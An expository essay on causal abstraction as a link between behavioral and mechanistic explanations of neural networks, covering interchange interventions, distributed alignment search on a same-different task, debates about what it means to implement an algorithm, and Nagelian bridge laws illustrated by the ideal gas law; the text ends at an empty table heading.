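# Causal abstraction as a bridge between behavioral and mechanistic explanations of neural networks

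## What causal abstraction is and what it might show

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal descriptions of the same system, one detailed and one simple. Roughly, it holds when the simple description stays correct even after someone changes part of the system. Researchers have applied the idea to weather patterns, brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks. A neural network computes by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects the next. The values that the units take on a given input are called activations.

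A behavioral explanation of a neural network relates its inputs to its outputs, while a mechanistic explanation describes what happens in between. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, people already know every low-level causal fact about a network because they can inspect its weights and activations, but a list of these facts gives little understanding. LIME, a popular behavioral method, fits a simple, readable model to a network's outputs near one input. It doesn't use the network's internals, so two networks that behave alike get the same explanation however differently they work. Causal abstraction aims for a short algorithm that a person can follow and that also matches what happens inside the network.

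Suppose a network passes a test of whether it behaves, under intervention, like a short algorithm. This might show that explanations stated in the algorithm's terms reduce to facts about weights and activations, that the algorithm's steps are real causes of what the network does, or only that it is safe, for certain purposes, to talk as if they were. These interpretations are easy to confuse, and the formal definition does not determine which of them hold.

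### The consistency condition

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A variable that depends on no others has a constant as its rule, which the experimenter overwrites to give the model an input. Running the model means starting with these variables and working forward until every variable has a value. Logic circuits fit this format, as do neural networks, with one variable for each unit. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and lets the rest of the model run. Downstream variables respond as they normally would, while upstream variables keep their values because the chosen variable no longer depends on them.

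In a small example, the low-level model has two inputs, A and B, each a whole number from 0 to 3, and an alarm that sounds when A + B is 3 or more. The high-level model has only two variables: S, a whole number from 0 to 6, and the alarm, which sounds when S is 3 or more. An abstraction map, usually written τ (tau), connects the two models by translating low-level states into high-level states. Here τ adds A and B and leaves the alarm unchanged, so "A is 0, B is 1, silent" becomes "S is 1, silent".

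Interventions need a translation too, usually written ω (omega). Setting A and B to particular values corresponds to setting S to their sum. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level model when, for every low-level intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where L and H are the low-level and high-level models and Run(L, i) is the full state that L reaches after the intervention i. In words, intervening low and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening high.

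*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a condition of this kind as two routes that lead to the same result. Suppose an intervention sets both A and B to 2. On the low-level route, the numbers add up to 4, the alarm sounds, and τ translates the resulting state into "S is 4, sounding". On the high-level route, ω translates the intervention into "set S to 4", and the high-level rule makes the alarm sound, which gives the same state. The two routes also give the same result for the other fifteen settings of A and B, and for interventions that force the alarm on or off.

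If we set A to 2 and leave B alone, the sum could be anything from 2 to 5, depending on B, and no setting of S corresponds to that. Beckers and Halpern describe the same difficulty with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level variables are the group totals. It is unclear what intervention on the totals would correspond to fixing voter 3's vote. The definition excludes such interventions. This is reasonable, but it makes every claim of causal abstraction relative to a list of allowed interventions, and the shorter the list, the easier the claim is to satisfy.

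Summing works for the alarm because A and B affect it in the same way, but it does not work in general. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, but experiments that changed it through diet gave conflicting results. Some found that a higher total raised the risk, and others found that it lowered it. LDL and HDL have opposite effects on the risk, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount while one raises the risk and the other lowers it. No rule that predicts the risk from the total alone can be right about both diets, so the consistency condition fails.

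An abstraction is constructive when each high-level variable depends on its own separate group of low-level variables, as S depends on A and B. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues show that any such abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables that have no high-level counterpart, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Going from A and B to S merges the variables and then their values, since 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 both become 4. Merging further could reduce S to two values, "under 3" and "3 or more", and the smaller model would still meet the condition for abstraction. So a low-level model can have several correct abstractions, and the condition does not by itself rank them.

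In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition for probabilistic models and called it exact transformation. They also required ω to preserve order, so that if one low-level intervention only adds settings to another, the same is true of their translations. Beckers and Halpern argued that exact transformation admits too much, and set out a series of stricter definitions. A uniform transformation must satisfy the condition whatever the probabilities of the low-level inputs. In a τ-abstraction, τ must reach every high-level state and must by itself determine ω. A strong abstraction covers every high-level intervention and every low-level one that τ can translate, and a constructive abstraction also requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relaxed exact agreement to agreement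 within a measured error. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to suit neural networks, where a high-level variable often corresponds to a pattern spread over many units. The experimenter therefore first needs an alignment map, an invertible re-description of the activations such as a rotation. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify several of these definitions mathematically and note that there is still no consensus about which one suits which situation. They also add a stricter definition, which requires each rule of the high-level model, taken separately, to match some assembly of low-level parts.

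Beckers and Halpern wanted stricter definitions of abstraction because two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. In their example, they fix the input of each model and allow no intervention except doing nothing. They then map every state of each model to the single state that the other actually reaches. Passing a test under these conditions shows nothing about whether the models are related, and the only reason is that the inputs and interventions are so limited.

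### Interchange interventions

For a trained network, nobody knows τ in advance, and the activations have too many possible settings to test them all. Interchange interventions get around both problems. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the units that supposedly carry some high-level variable. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, the base, replacing those units' activations with the recorded ones, and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. Making the corresponding swap in the high-level model is usually simple arithmetic.

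Suppose someone trains a network to run an alarm with a switch, which sounds when the switch is on and the sum is 3 or more. The hypothesis is that a certain group of units carries the sum. Let the base input be 0 and 1 with the switch on, and the source input 2 and 2 with the switch off. The network is correctly silent on both. In the high-level model, putting the source's sum into the base run gives a sum of 4 with the switch on, so the alarm should sound. If copying those units' values from the source run into the base run makes the network sound the alarm, it has produced an output that neither input produces by itself. That is hard to explain unless the units carry the sum, or at least the fact that it has reached 3. Without the switch, the experiment would provide almost no evidence for the hypothesis, because the alarm would depend on the sum alone, and copying a whole layer of units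 from the source run would reproduce the source's output whatever the units encoded.

Geiger and colleagues also use the runs to fill in the missing part of τ. They map the activations of the group of units on each input to the value of the high-level variable on that input. If two inputs with different sums produce the same activations in the group, no such mapping exists, and the hypothesis that the group carries the sum is false.

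Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Agreement in 92 of 100 trials gives an IIA of 0.92. To find the part of the network that gives a high score, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a suitable rotation of the activations.

A score of 0.92 has to be compared with the score expected by chance. If the high-level model predicts an alarm in half of the trials, a network that guessed would score about 0.5, and 0.92 is 84 percent of the way from there to a perfect score. But if the model predicts silence in 90 of the 100 trials, a network that never sounds the alarm scores 0.90, and 0.92 is only 20 percent of the way from there to a perfect score. Trials that use the same input as both base and source do not help either, because IIA on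 those trials is just ordinary input–output accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note.

A perfect IIA score doesn't guarantee that the consistency condition holds, because the condition compares whole states and IIA compares only outputs. A high-level model could contain an extra variable that never affects the alarm, and no interchange intervention would expose it. In the extreme case where the alarm never sounds in either the network or the model, any account of the inner workings would score 1.0.

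IIA is one way to measure approximate abstraction, which is abstraction that holds up to a measured error. In general, the experimenter has to choose how to measure the distance between two high-level states, how much weight to give each intervention, and whether to report the average error, the worst error or something else. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. When the low-level sum is also rounded down for comparison, the two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Whether that is a small error depends on what the sums are for.

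### Reduce, vindicate, license

If a high-level model passes the test, exactly or nearly, one possible conclusion is that the high-level account reduces to the low-level one, meaning that the first can be derived from the second. For the original alarm, the derivation takes one line, which replaces A + B with S in the alarm's rule. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of reduction requires bridge laws, which are statements that connect the terms of two theories, and τ looks like a candidate. Another possible conclusion is that the test vindicates the high-level account by showing that its states are real causes and not just a convenient summary of the causes underneath. The most modest conclusion is that the test only licenses the account for a stated purpose, such as predicting what a network will do on inputs of a certain kind.

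In two sentences, Rubenstein and colleagues move from licensing the use of a high-level model to vindicating its variables as causes. They write that, given an exact transformation, the high-level model "suffices" for reasoning about interventions on its variables. In particular, they continue, one can view these variables as causal entities, and not only as functions of the "truly" causal entities below. That step needs an argument, especially since they say in their closing discussion that there is no such thing as a "correct" model. One well-known view of causation readily supplies it. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, uses a minimal criterion on which X causes Y, in given circumstances, if some intervention that changes X would change Y. Raising S from 2 to 3 changes the alarm from silent to sounding, so S is a cause of the alarm. This will not persuade someone who thinks that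 only A and B are causes and that S merely summarizes them, since the criterion requires only difference-making. So whether passing the test for causal abstraction vindicates anything depends in part on what one already thinks a cause is.

Examples that Beckers and Halpern devised for a different purpose show that the verdicts also differ in particular cases. In one, an object above the ground has a velocity, a height and a mass. The high-level model contains only its kinetic energy (half the mass times the velocity squared) and its potential energy (9.81 times the mass times the height). Both quantities follow from the low-level variables by textbook formulas, so their reduction is complete. But the high-level model is wrong about interventions on the mass alone. Whatever the mass, a suitable velocity and height will give any pair of energies, so the official translation of "set the mass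 to m" is "do nothing". Yet with velocity and height held at 1, doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern save the model by restricting the allowed interventions to those that set all three low-level variables together.

Their example of a picture, 100 pixels by 100, seems to be a case of license without vindication. The high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, a quarter of the picture, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and setting one generally restricts the values the other can take. Setting both counts at once, within that limit, causes no trouble, and a model that uses them could predict very well a visual effect that depends on both. A critic could still fairly object that two overlapping counts are not two separate causes, which might undermine the vindication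 but not the license.

With trained networks, vindication usually comes without reduction. If a hundred well-chosen interchange interventions all come out as predicted, we have good grounds for thinking that some internal variable plays the same causal role in the network as in the algorithm, even though nobody has derived this from the weights. This evidence is experimental and covers only the interventions that researchers have tried.

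What a causal abstraction result justifies depends on what it is used for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, after a suitable re-description of the system's variables. They accept that a true claim of this kind may explain rather little. They find it hard to imagine what more anybody could demand from an explanation of one precisely delimited behavior of one artifact at one time. But people almost always want to know more, such as what a network will do on untried inputs or after further training, often on a task without defined boundaries. An internal variable that an experimenter finds on a narrow set of inputs may not exist outside that set. The same result can therefore justify using the algorithm to control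 the network on familiar inputs without justifying predictions about unfamiliar ones.

Explanatory autonomy is the degree to which a high-level explanation holds without reference to low-level detail. Part of the philosophical debate assumes that explanations at different levels compete and only one can be best. Woodward's critics Weslake and Franklin-Hall imagine that fundamental physics is complete and calculation takes no effort, and ask whether we would then have any reason to prefer a higher-level explanation. Woodward objects that an explanation that exists "in principle" is not yet one that anybody has produced. Richard Feynman had helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave, but in the mid-1950s he still said he did not understand why superconductivity occurred. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it by showing what superconductivity depends on.

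Neural networks come fairly close to the imagined situation. A network has a complete low-level theory that a computer can run, yet people still ask for higher-level explanations. This does not settle the argument with Weslake and Franklin-Hall, who already grant that human limitations give a practical reason for such explanations. But it does suggest that asking whether an explanation is autonomous or not is too crude. Woodward writes of "the respects and the extent" to which an explanation is autonomous, and ties both to conditional irrelevance, which holds when low-level details make no further difference to the outcome once the high-level values are fixed.

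In the original alarm, the individual numbers make no difference once the sum is fixed. If the sum is 4, the alarm sounds whether the numbers were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3, so "it sounded because the sum reached 3" is a complete explanation without them. But suppose the alarm is also louder the larger A is. The sum still fully explains why the alarm sounded, but we need to know A to explain why it was so loud.

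## A network that judges same and different

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation within the left pair is the same as the relation within the right pair. For two apples and two cups, the answer is yes, because both pairs match. For an apple with a cup and a shoe with a hat, it is also yes, because neither pair matches. For two apples and a shoe with a hat, it is no. The alarm was simple enough to understand without a test, but people have long disagreed about what has to happen inside anything that gets the answers to this task right.

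The psychologist David Premack used the task in 1983 and suggested that success might depend on a kind of symbolic thought that only language makes possible. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) review later studies in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*. Chimpanzees succeeded at the task only if they had first learned to judge single pairs as same or different. Crows also succeeded after training on simpler problems. Some researchers concluded that any creature that can judge sameness must have a mental symbol for it. But newborn babies and bees are also sensitive to sameness, so this reasoning implies that nearly all creatures have such symbols, and it cannot explain why some versions of the task are much harder than others.

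Gary Marcus brought neural networks into the dispute in 2001 by arguing that standard ones could not learn even simple equality in a way that carried over to new objects. Geiger and colleagues found that this depends on how the experimenter encodes the objects. If each object has its own input unit, training never changes the weights from the units of objects absent from the training data, so the output for a new object depends on untrained weights. If a random list of numbers represents each object, every example uses all the input units, and the networks did generalize to new objects. On the hierarchical task, a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best performance. Geiger and colleagues also reused a network trained only on simple equality for all three comparisons. It scored above chance before any training on the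 hierarchical task, and almost perfectly within 2,000 examples.

The obvious algorithm for the task is a circuit with three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they don't. The gate Left compares the objects in the left pair, Right compares those in the right pair, and Answer compares Left with Right. But a program could store the first object, do all the comparing in one final step, and give the same answers on every input. So a network's correct answers, even for new objects, are not evidence that it uses the circuit rather than this program.

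### A network built by hand

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with weights chosen by hand so that it implements the circuit. Its units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The four objects are x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. The first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair, in both directions:

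h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer combines them:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

The output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

where 0 means yes and any positive number means no.

If the left pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0; otherwise, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. So h1 + h2 is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. h3 + h4 works the same way for the right pair, so there are only four possible combinations of the two sums.

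| Left pair | Right pair | Total before the last ReLU | y | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| mismatch | match | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| match | mismatch | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| mismatch | mismatch | −1.98 | 0 | yes | yes |

The two weights of −0.99 have to be negative. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output no. The formula for a larger version of the network in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs in the same places. The network could do without these two weights when the objects are only 0 and 1, but it needs them when objects can be other numbers. Two mismatched pairs may then differ by unequal amounts, and a network that used k1 + k2 alone would output no. Even with the weights, the network fails if one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's, so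 it matches the circuit exactly for 0 and 1 but not for all numbers.

To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network, we group h1 and h2 under Left, and h3 and h4 under Right. Each gate has the value 1 if the two units in its group are equal. Answer corresponds to y and has the value 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit, so we drop it.

In this example, the base input is 1, 0, 0, 0, so the left pair is a mismatch and the right pair is a match. In the network, the first hidden layer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0. The output y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. In the circuit, Left is 0 and Right is 1, so Answer is 0, which also means no.

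For the interchange intervention, let the source be 1, 1, 0, 1, where the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. Its first hidden layer is 0, 0, 0, 1, and its output is also no. We copy h1 and h2 from the source run into the base run. All four units in the first hidden layer are then 0, so y is 0 and the output changes to yes. In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets Left to 1 while Right stays at 1, so Answer becomes 1. The network and the circuit therefore give the same output, even though neither input produces it by itself.

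The rest of the network uses h1 and h2 only through their sum, and h3 and h4 only through theirs, so the four rows of the table cover every interchange intervention. This is also a case of conditional irrelevance, because once we know that a pair is a mismatch, it makes no further difference whether x1 or x2 is larger. The circuit's rules follow from the weights by simple algebra, so this is a reduction in the sense of a derivation.

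The derivation assumes that the hidden units take only values that some input produces. If an experimenter forced h1 and h2 both to be 1, the map would translate this as a match because the units are equal. But their sum would be 2, so if the right pair matched, the network would output no while the circuit would output yes. Geiger and colleagues therefore restrict the interventions in a constructive abstraction to values that actually occur. The larger version, which compares three shapes, has 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the agreement for this version.

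### Finding the rotation

Training has no particular reason to give each relation its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2", where 1 stands for true. It has two hidden units:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2, h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

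The output is true if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The natural hypothesis is that h1 carries x1 and h2 carries x2. We can test this with the base 0, 1 and the source 1, 1. Copying x1 from the source should make both values true, so the output should be true. But copying h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is false.

The hypothesis fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating (h1, h2) back recovers x1 and x2 exactly. If we swap the first rotated coordinate instead of h1 and then undo the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is true, as predicted. The rotation is a simple alignment map. Applying and then undoing it without a swap leaves the output unchanged.

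In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The experimenter picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each high-level variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the procedure runs the network on a base input and one or more source inputs, rotates the chosen layer's activations, and replaces the base's coordinates for a variable with the source's. It then rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with what the high-level model predicts for the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation in many small steps that reduce the error, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Researchers still use the method on language models, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same steps.

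Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network that had learned the hierarchical equality task perfectly, including on objects absent from its training data. They trained the rotation for each high-level model on 640,000 example swaps. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each layer across two layer sizes, 16 and 32 neurons, and several numbers of assigned coordinates. Half of the correct outputs were yes and half were no, so chance is 0.50.

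| High-level variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and Right, DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left and Right, best block of neighboring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left and Right, neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left only, DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In layer 1, the rotation gives a perfect score, while groups of neurons do badly. Scores fall in later layers, probably because the network has by then combined the two relations into an answer. The layer has 16 neurons, and the perfect score used 8 rotated coordinates for each relation. One coordinate per relation still gave 0.88, and two gave 0.97, so most of the relevant information lies in very few directions.

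The evidence that no grouping of neurons would work is weaker than the table may suggest. The search tried only blocks of neighboring neurons, but there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of the 32 neurons. It missed at least one better grouping, the neurons closest to the learned rotation, which scored 0.73.

DAS can also miss good solutions. With 16 neurons, it reached 1.00 for Left and Right together but only 0.90 for Left alone, although the rotation that works for both should also work for one of them. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed. The high scores have a different weakness. They are the best of three runs and were measured on the examples used to train the rotation, though Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on unseen examples.

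With that caution, the last row of the table is the most informative. An algorithm that stores the first object and leaves everything else to a final step solves the task perfectly, yet DAS scored barely above chance at finding that stored object. The good score for Left alone is consistent with the circuit, because dropping Right from the circuit leaves a model with only Left.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates assigned to Left might contain the two objects themselves, with the comparison happening only later in the network. If so, swapping these coordinates would still have the same effect as swapping the relation. They kept the learned rotation fixed and trained another one inside the coordinates for Left to look for the identity of the first object. The score was at most 0.51, which suggests that these coordinates encode the relation without the objects.

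The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an older language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and one for whether the first word entailed the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00. But another rotation, within the coordinates for the relation between the words, found the identity of a word with a score of up to 0.98. Those coordinates therefore mostly stored the two words rather than the relation between them. So a perfect IIA shows that swapping some coordinates has the predicted effects, but not that the network has already computed the high-level variable at that point.

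Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because DAS has more to search through in a large random network. The control therefore supports the result for layers of 16 and 32 neurons, but would not support a similar score in a very large layer.

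### When does a system implement an algorithm?

The hand-built network and the trained one both seem to implement the circuit, but the trained one does so only after a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts both as implementations because it requires only that the algorithm be a constructive abstraction of the system after some admissible, invertible re-description.

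Whether a network implements the circuit therefore depends on which re-descriptions count as admissible. Only the hand-built network is known to implement it without any re-description, but both networks do if we admit rotations. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions and with no restriction on re-descriptions, every network implements every algorithm for its task. One reason to favor linear maps such as rotations is that later parts of a system can easily use information that is available in linear form. This is only a rule of thumb, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map can disentangle.

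Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another circuit for the same task. It has a gate Left, as before, but nothing depends on it. Another gate, Whole, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies Whole. A new variable, defined as 1 when Left and Whole match, is 1 exactly when the right-hand pair matches, so it behaves just like Right. The circuit becomes the original three-gate circuit when described with Left and this new variable, and the re-description is invertible.

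Intuitively, this circuit works differently from the original, because fixing Left does not change the output, while in the original it can reverse the answer. The re-description avoids this problem by translating "set Left to 1" into two simultaneous changes, fixing Left at 1 and replacing the rule for Whole with one that compares only the right pair. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the original algorithm, and to treat our reluctance as a sign that the explanation is poor. That seems too generous if we care about damage. A fault in Left would be harmless in this circuit but serious in the original, and calling them the same algorithm obscures this difference. Allowing only rotations would exclude the example, because comparing two values for equality is not a linear operation.

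The idea that implementation depends on causal structure is much older than DAS. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He was answering the worry that implementation is trivial. Hilary Putnam had argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B. The rock's physical state is slightly different in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, so if we label the odd minutes A and the even minutes B, the rock counts as running the machine.

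Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the labels describe only what actually happened. To implement the machine, a system must go from A to B however it reached A, and it must also follow the machine's other transitions, including those a particular run never uses. An interchange intervention tests this requirement by putting part of a network into a state by an unusual route and checking whether the rest of the network responds as it normally would to that state.

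Chalmers also saw that this requirement is not enough. Given suitable labels, any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he relies on automata whose states have many separate parts. If a state has 1,000 parts with 10 possible values each, the system must meet at least 10^1000 conditions, and an arbitrary object has practically no chance of doing so. This estimate is convincing for a rock with a mapping chosen in advance, but less convincing when a computer searches a vast number of mappings for one that fits, as DAS does.

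Chalmers also considers it natural to require that each part of the computation correspond to a distinct physical region, though he allows alternatives. The hand-built network meets this requirement because Left and Right have their own units, but the trained network doesn't, because the rotated coordinates for Left and Right are spread over the same neurons. A strict version of the requirement would therefore exclude the result DAS was meant to deliver, along with the unwanted case of the circuit with the idle gate. Replacing the requirement with a limit to rotations keeps the DAS result, but that limit needs its own defense.

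### What the swaps add to behavior

The circuit and the algorithm that stores the first object give the same output for every input, so behavioral tests cannot distinguish them. Interventions did distinguish them, with scores of 1.00 and 0.52 in layer 1. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that classify digit images. When the ink in the training images correlated with the size of the digit, accuracy on new images of the same kind could not show which of the two a network was using.

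The equality network's first layer has directions that encode whether the left pair matches and others that encode whether the right pair matches. Changing either set changes the output as the circuit predicts, so the two relations are causes of the output by Woodward's difference-making criterion. The evidence therefore supports a stronger claim than license, because the circuit is more than a useful way to predict answers. The claim is still weaker than the reduction we had for the hand-built network, because nobody has derived the circuit's rules from the trained weights.

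How much the claim explains depends partly on whether the same steps work for new objects. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who compares shapes and faces correctly and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the circuit, the same steps should work for a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails with the arrows, then whatever stood for Right represented at most the sameness of faces. The trained network passed a test of this kind on new random vectors, which is good evidence that it compares objects in general rather than memorizing particular ones. However, all of those vectors came in the same format, and the network has learned to detect when two lists of numbers are identical. That relation is much narrower than the sameness people recognize, for example between two pictures of the same apple taken from different angles.

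## Temperature and the gas law: abstraction compared with Nagel's bridge laws

Philosophers of science often use the derivation of the ideal gas law to illustrate the kind of derivation that the trained equality network still lacks. The example shows what such a derivation has to contain. Under the ideal gas law, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature, so gas in a sealed can presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter. Experimenters found the law by measuring gases, and physicists later derived it from the motion of molecules.

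### From molecules to the gas law

Suppose n molecules, each of mass m, bounce around in a box of length L whose end wall has area A. A molecule that moves toward the end wall with speed vx bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2m·vx. It hits the wall again after a time of 2L/vx, so its average push is m·vx²/L. To get the pressure p, we add up the pushes of all the molecules and divide by A. Since the volume V is A times L,

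pV = nm × (average of vx²)

If the molecules have no preferred direction, the average of vx² is one third of the average of the full speed squared. A molecule's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so with E for the mean kinetic energy,

pV = (2/3)nE

So far this is all mechanics, and temperature has not appeared. It enters through one more premise:

T = (2/3)E/k

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts energy into degrees. Substituting T for E gives the ideal gas law, pV = nkT. The premise that links T to E is the bridge law.

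Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* gives a reason to believe the bridge law linking temperature to mean kinetic energy. If a frictionless piston separates two gases in a cylinder, it moves until their pressures are equal. One gas may still have a few fast molecules and the other many slow ones. The piston then keeps jiggling and passes energy from the fast molecules to the slow ones until the mean kinetic energies are equal too. Bodies left in contact also reach the same temperature, so temperature corresponds to mean kinetic energy, and k only sets the scale between them.

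The derivation has a second bridge law, which most textbooks leave unstated. Kuipers (1982) points out in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics* that we also have to identify the pressure a gauge measures with the average force the molecules exert on each unit area of wall.

### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

The best-known version of Nagel's account, from 1961, sets two conditions for reduction. Connectability requires a bridge law for every term of the reduced theory that the reducing theory lacks. Derivability requires the laws of the reduced theory to follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge laws.

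Nagel concluded that bridge laws are not true by definition, because "temperature" does not mean "mean kinetic energy". They could still be conventions that scientists adopt or factual hypotheses that evidence supports, and in 1961 he did not choose between the two. Van Riel (2011), in *Nagelian Reduction Beyond the Nagel-Model*, argues from Nagel's other remarks that he took bridge laws to state identities, or at least lawlike relations, that we learn from evidence. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a weaker version of Nagel's account in which, according to Tešić, a mere correlation is enough.

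If temperature is mean kinetic energy, they are one property, and it makes no sense to ask why they go together. That question remains if they are only correlated. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this point about pain. Even if pain occurs exactly when a certain neural state does, we can still ask why that state comes with pain and not with an itch, so the bridge law itself needs explaining.

In *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, Needham (2010) denies that temperature is mean kinetic energy. The molecules of a gas always have a mean kinetic energy, but the gas has a temperature only at equilibrium. In molecular terms, a gas is at equilibrium when its molecules' energies follow the Boltzmann distribution. The usual formula for that distribution contains the temperature, so a definition of temperature that relies on it is circular. For an ideal gas, we can seemingly avoid this circularity by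 writing the formula with the mean energy instead of the temperature. Needham's broader point is harder to answer. Bridge laws are substantial claims, so the gas law reduces to mechanics plus the bridge laws, rather than to mechanics alone.

### Heating as an intervention

In a causal abstraction of the gas, the low-level model contains the position and velocity of every molecule and the positions of the walls. The high-level model has three variables, V, T and p, and one rule, p = nkT/V, where n, the number of molecules, is fixed. The abstraction map τ turns the mean kinetic energy into T and the average force on the walls into p.

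Doubling the temperature is a single intervention in the high-level model, but there are countless ways to do it at the level of molecules. We could multiply every molecule's speed by 1.41, which doubles its energy, or triple the energy of a randomly chosen half of the molecules. Either way the pressure doubles, because it depends only on the mean energy. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes a simulated gas, requires every low-level version of an intervention to have the same high-level effect.

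Some ways of doubling the energy break the condition. If all the extra energy goes into motion along the length of the box, the pressure on the end walls quadruples at first, while the pressure on the side walls stays the same. Throwing the box across the room also raises the molecules' mean kinetic energy, but it doesn't heat the gas. We therefore have to exclude such interventions, or wait for the gas to settle and measure energy relative to the box. The derivation dealt with the first problem by assuming that the molecules have no preferred direction. The abstraction replaces that assumption with a restriction on interventions.

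A law can also hold under an intervention whose effect the causal model predicts incorrectly. Suppose someone slowly pushes a piston into an insulated cylinder until the gas has half its original volume. Molecules that bounce off the advancing piston speed up, so the gas gets hotter. If its molecules are single atoms, as in helium, the temperature rises by a factor of 1.59 and the pressure by a factor of 3.17. These values satisfy the gas law. But the high-level model treats V and T as separate inputs, so if we translate the push as halving V alone, the model predicts that the pressure will only double. To fix this, we can translate the push as an intervention on both V and T, or give the model a rule by which compression raises T.

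The gas law doesn't determine which variables are causes. In a rigid can, heating the gas raises its pressure. Under a piston with a fixed weight on top, heating the gas raises its volume but doesn't change the pressure. The same equation holds in both set-ups, but the right causal model is different.

### The two kinds of connection compared

| | Bridge law | Abstraction map |
|---|---|---|
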